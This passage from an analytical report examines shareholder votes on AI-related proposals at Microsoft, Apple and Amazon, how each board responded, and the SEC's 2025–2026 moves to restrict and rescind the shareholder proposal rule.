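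Investors also became less willing to support shareholder proposals in general. Support for the human rights hotspots proposal at Microsoft fell from 32.0% to 27.5% between 2024 and 2025, and support for a proposal requesting a packaging report at Amazon fell from 28.6% to 13.6%. This trend probably contributed to the 23-point fall in support for the data request at Microsoft, but that fall was about five times as large as the fall for the hotspots proposal at the same meetings.

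Who filed a proposal doesn't explain much about its support either, except in extreme cases. The AFL-CIO filed both the Apple proposal that won 37.5% of the vote and the Amazon committee proposal that won 9.7%. Its index funds filed the 2025 assessment proposal at Amazon, according to Glass Lewis, which won 10.3%. Glass Lewis also calculated that the 12 proposals the AFL-CIO's reserve fund filed in the first half of 2024 averaged 30.2%, so investors were not automatically voting against its proposals. As You Sow, an environmental shareholder group, led the 2024 oil and gas proposal, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft shareholders reject proposals to further study AI's risks to its business*.

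The censorship proposal won the least support, at 0.7%. Requests with similar themes did about as badly, whether or not they concerned AI. A request for an audit of censorship risks in Microsoft's European security programme won 0.8% at the same meeting, and one for a report on "viewpoint restriction" at Amazon won 0.8% in 2024. The human rights due diligence proposal, on the same Microsoft ballot, won 26.3%. GeekWire linked interest in the subject to a summer of protests over the Israeli military's use of Microsoft technology, which suggests that events in the news can also affect support.

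Stewart and Meng concluded that AI proposals receive more support than others. The 15 they studied averaged 30% independent support, compared with 16% for 400 environmental and social proposals in the year to June 2024. Much of the difference came from proposals at Meta, Alphabet and Netflix. The seven at Microsoft, Apple and Amazon averaged 21%, and the six that followed at Amazon and Microsoft in 2025 averaged about 12%. Stewart and Meng's survey ended in March 2025, before this drop.

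The counts are good evidence that support for the data request fell sharply after December 2024, but fourteen votes at three companies are too few to tell these explanations apart. The proposals differed in subject, timing and wording all at once, and several were repeats, so they are not independent observations.

Apple's *Form 8-K* (2026) lists no AI proposal for 2026. In May, Amazon's shareholders rejected proposals on data centres and on worker input on AI, according to Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN) AGM 2026 summary* (2026), but the support levels are unconfirmed. Microsoft's *Annual Meeting* (2026) gives the meeting date as 8 December 2026, so there are no results yet.

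## How Microsoft, Apple and Amazon responded

The boards of all three companies recommended voting against the AI proposals. Microsoft and Apple both published more about AI in the months after their first votes, but Microsoft had promised its report before shareholders voted, and Apple's new principles came with a product launch. There is less evidence about how Amazon responded.

### Microsoft and the misinformation report

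Microsoft's board opposed the 2023 proposal because it considered a separate report unnecessary given the company's other reporting. Microsoft told shareholders that it already reported on disinformation under EU and Australian codes of practice, and that its September 2023 report under the EU code covered generative AI. In July 2023 it had also promised the US government that it would publish an annual report on how it governs AI, including its approach to misinformation, with the first edition due before June 2024.

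The filers had also criticised Microsoft for eliminating its AI ethics and society team. Microsoft replied that closing what remained of the team had affected seven people, and that nearly 350 employees worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. At the meeting, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described the company's training and pre-release reviews. He said the public also wanted laws holding every business to common standards, as GeekWire reported.

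Microsoft published its first Responsible AI Transparency Report in May 2024, five months after the vote. The filers thought the report's best evidence on misinformation was an outside test of Microsoft Designer, an image generator. According to Open MIC, the tool produced harmful content in 12% of the scenarios tested by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, and that fell to 3.6% after Microsoft adjusted the safety settings. Open MIC said the report would be far more useful if it followed this example more often.

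Elsewhere, the filers found that Microsoft described its procedures but gave few results. Microsoft explained how it tests for jailbreaks, the tricks users try to get around a model's safeguards, but not how often they succeed. It said employees had flagged more than 300 potentially harmful uses of its products in 2023, but not how many its leadership had upheld. It also mentioned 30 responsible AI tools without defining them. The filers wanted figures that outsiders could compare from year to year, and refiled the proposal in July 2024.

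Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting* for 2024 calls the requested report "duplicative". The board cited the Designer test, saying the safeguards were 88% effective at first and 96% effective after the changes. It also cited Microsoft's twice-yearly reports under the EU code, which include detailed figures on disinformation. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that Microsoft measured nothing. But one test of one image generator is weak evidence about chatbots and search, and the proposal also asked about risks to Microsoft's own finances.

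The 2023 vote did not cause Microsoft to publish the transparency report, because Microsoft had promised the report five months earlier. The filing of the resolution is a slightly more likely cause, since Open MIC's *Microsoft Investors Demand Answers on Misinformation and Disinformation Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) announced the filing on 12 July, the same month as the promise. However, government pressure is a much more likely explanation, because Microsoft was one of seven companies that made voluntary AI commitments to the White House that month.

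The vote may still have influenced what went into the report. Open MIC noted that several parts matched the proposal's concerns, but also that Microsoft did not present the report as a response. Microsoft had told shareholders before the vote that the report would cover misinformation, so that section is weak evidence of the vote's influence. In 2024 the board said it was considering input from investors, among others, for future editions. This is evidence that Microsoft was listening to investors, but not that the vote changed anything in particular.

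Microsoft published a second edition in June 2025. It is unconfirmed whether that edition or any later one measures misinformation more fully. The filers' proposal was not on the December 2025 ballot, although its 18.7% support in 2024 had cleared the 15% needed for a third vote. Their reason for not bringing it back is also unconfirmed, so its absence does not show that Microsoft had satisfied them.

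### Microsoft and the other proposals

The data sourcing proposal won 36.2% in 2024. If high support were enough to change Microsoft's disclosure, this proposal should have had the clearest effect. Microsoft's proxy statement names the filer as the National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a conservative US group, so LGIM voted for at least one AI proposal from a conservative filer. NLPC presented a nearly identical request a year later. According to its *NLPC Again Presses Microsoft to Increase AI Risk Transparency* (2025), it still wanted Microsoft to report more on the risks of using external data improperly and to disclose its safeguards. The second filing shows that Microsoft had not done enough to make NLPC drop the request, although filers have an interest in calling a company's disclosure inadequate.

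On oil and gas, Microsoft relied on its Energy Principles of March 2022, under which it sells standard software to any energy company but provides engineers to develop specialised extraction services only for those that have publicly committed to net zero. The board also argued that global climate reporting standards do not require a company to report on emissions from one group of customers. As You Sow complained in *Microsoft AGM* (2025) that a year later Microsoft had neither responded to the proposal nor disclosed more about the climate effects of these contracts. The group contrasted Microsoft with Google, which had committed not to build custom AI for oil and gas extraction.

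Microsoft announced changes in response to concerns about human rights. On 5 November 2025, a month before shareholders voted on its human rights due diligence, it told them about a new Trusted Technology Review portal and extra steps in its checks in a supplement to its proxy statement. This suggests that Microsoft wanted investors to consider the changes when they voted. The supplement is better evidence of shareholder influence than the transparency report, but the influence would have come from the approaching vote, not its result. Press reports and protests about the Israeli military's use of Microsoft technology could also explain the changes.

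The filers were not satisfied. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) argues that Microsoft's checks still fail to prevent misuse. The proposal is on the ballot again for 8 December 2026. Its filers hold more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, up from $80 million the year before.

### Apple

Apple first tried to keep the AFL-CIO's proposal off the ballot. It argued that the proposal dealt with ordinary business operations and sought to micromanage the company, both grounds for exclusion under SEC rules. Disney made the same argument about a similar request. *SEC Staff Unable to Concur with No Action Requests* (Ervine, 2024) reported in January that SEC staff agreed with neither company. Apple could still have excluded the proposal at its own legal risk, but it put the proposal to a vote.

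In its opposition statement, Apple's board called the requested report extremely broad and premature in a developing field, and said it could force Apple to reveal strategic plans to competitors. The objection about competitors is weak, because the proposal allowed Apple to leave out proprietary information. The objection to breadth is stronger, because a report on "the use of AI in business operations" could cover anything from hiring software to the iPhone camera.

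In June 2024, less than four months after the vote, Apple published four principles for responsible AI. It said it would build tools that meet specific user needs, represent its users authentically, take care at each stage of design to identify possible misuse, and protect privacy. On privacy, Apple said it did not train its foundation models on users' private data or interactions.

The principles meet the part of the AFL-CIO's request that was for any ethical guidelines Apple had adopted. They also partly address LGIM's complaint that Apple had published no principles for its use of AI. But they concern the AI in Apple's products, while the AFL-CIO had asked mainly about AI in Apple's business operations, including its effect on workers. The four short principles also give investors little information about who at Apple is responsible for AI risk.

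The timing of Apple's principles fits a response to the vote, which won 37.5%, but it fits other explanations at least as well. Apple published them in a technical article on the models behind Apple Intelligence, the set of generative AI features it announced the same day. Apple markets itself on privacy, so it had good commercial reasons to explain how it trained those models. In July 2024 it also joined the voluntary commitments that Microsoft and others had made to the White House a year earlier. LGIM may have had some influence through its meeting with Apple, but there is no public evidence that Apple acted because of LGIM or the vote. LGIM still wanted more disclosure in February 2025.

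### Amazon

Amazon's board opposed the 2024 proposal for an AI committee and the 2025 proposal for an outside assessment of board oversight. Its detailed reasons are unconfirmed, as is whether Amazon later changed which committee oversees AI. The AFL-CIO's index funds filed the 2025 proposal a year after the committee proposal failed, which suggests the union federation did not think Amazon had fixed the problem.

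Amazon did appoint Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher and entrepreneur, to its board in April 2024. The appointment came the month before the vote, so the result could not have prompted it. The pending proposal might have encouraged it, but a company investing heavily in AI had good reason to want Ng anyway. Adding an expert director also falls short of creating the dedicated committee that the AFL-CIO wanted.

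The origin of Amazon's main AI safety publication of the period is better documented. On 21 May 2024, the day before the vote, Amazon and 15 other companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their most capable models. Amazon published its framework in February 2025, in time for the next summit in Paris. It covers dangers such as models helping people develop chemical or biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It does little to answer the shareholders' examples, which were biased hiring software, police use of doorbell videos and military drones.

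### The SEC's changes in 2025

Apple tried and failed to exclude the AFL-CIO proposal when SEC guidance was relatively favourable to filers. In 2025 the SEC replaced that guidance with Staff Legal Bulletin 14M, which restored an older approach to micromanagement. Grogan-Fenn (2025) reports in *Shareholder Setback* that the change made proposals easier to exclude and led to a surge in no-action requests. Apple's argument would probably have had a better chance under the new guidance. Votes on AI still continued, and three of the six shareholder proposals on Microsoft's December 2025 ballot were directly about AI.

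The dispute over exclusions at Microsoft that year was about a proposal unrelated to AI, in which John Chevedden, a frequent filer, asked for an independent board chair. *Additional Information Regarding 2025 Annual Shareholders Meeting* (2025) gives Microsoft's account. The company asked SEC staff on 1 August to agree that Chevedden had submitted the proposal too late. The US government shut down on 1 October, and the staff stopped answering such requests. On 21 October, Microsoft withdrew its request and published a proxy statement without the proposal, saying that Chevedden had no verifiable record of submitting it on time. Before the shutdown, the staff had agreed that Microsoft could exclude another proposal, from Chris Mueller, because Mueller did not meet the share ownership rules.

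Chevedden insisted that the proposal was on time. In *Sandra Peterson, Chair of the Microsoft Governance Committee, Deserves Your Against Vote*, he accused Microsoft of refusing to wait for the SEC and urged shareholders to oppose Peterson's re-election. Companies do not need the SEC staff's permission to exclude a proposal, as Cooley's *Microsoft Excludes Chevedden Proposal on Procedural Grounds Without No-Action Relief* points out, but most have sought it. One reason is that the SEC can take enforcement action over a wrongful exclusion, according to Hutchinson and Ramonas's *Microsoft in Rare Move Skips SEC Input to Bar Investor Plan*. The law firm BCLP called Microsoft's decision to skip this step unusual but not unprecedented.

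Because of the exclusion, Microsoft's shareholders lost a chance to vote on whether one person should be both chair and chief executive. LGIM's policy opposes combining the two roles.

In November 2025 SEC staff said that, even after the shutdown, they would give no view on exclusions until the end of September 2026, unless a company argued that a proposal was improper under state law. A company could still leave out a proposal if it believed it had grounds, and a filer who disagreed would have to go to court or campaign against directors. Both are much harder for a small shareholder than writing to the SEC. Apple's 2026 ballot had no AI proposal, but it is unconfirmed whether Apple excluded one.

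### The plan to end the federal rule

On 16 September 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8, arguing that it exceeds the agency's legal authority and intrudes on state law. State law and each company's governing documents would then determine whether a company had to print a shareholder's proposal. The ownership requirements and resubmission thresholds would disappear with the rule, so a proposal that had won 15% support would no longer have federal protection from exclusion when resubmitted.

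A shareholder might still raise a proposal at the meeting, but this is much less useful when most investors vote beforehand. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) would also give companies more freedom to vote the proxies they hold on proposals missing from their proxy materials, though shareholders could opt out for their own shares. A separate SEC proposal would end notices of exempt solicitation, the public filings that Chevedden and the human rights filers used to put their case to other Microsoft investors.

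Microsoft, Apple and Amazon are incorporated in three different states, so they could end up with different rules. Webb and Gambetta (2026), in *SEC shareholder proposal changes*, report warnings of a "race to bottom" between states. They also report that experts think litigation could pause the rescission. Opponents were also lobbying Congress. McRitchie (2026), in *Lobby Day*, published talking points for meetings with lawmakers on 1 December.

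Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027 despite the SEC's plan, according to Holloway (2026) in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*. Mr. CorpGov (2026) reported in *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* that NLPC, the group behind the data proposals, had filed a proposal asking for this and obtained the agreement in a settlement. NLPC announced the agreement on its website, but the exact terms are unconfirmed. Microsoft's financial year ends in June and its annual meeting is in December, so the agreement should cover the December 2027 meeting if "2027" means the calendar year, but may not if it means the financial year.

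The link between a shareholder's request and a company's action is clearer here than for any of the AI disclosures, because Microsoft made the promise to settle the proposal, which then did not go to a vote. It is unconfirmed whether Apple or Amazon has made a similar promise.
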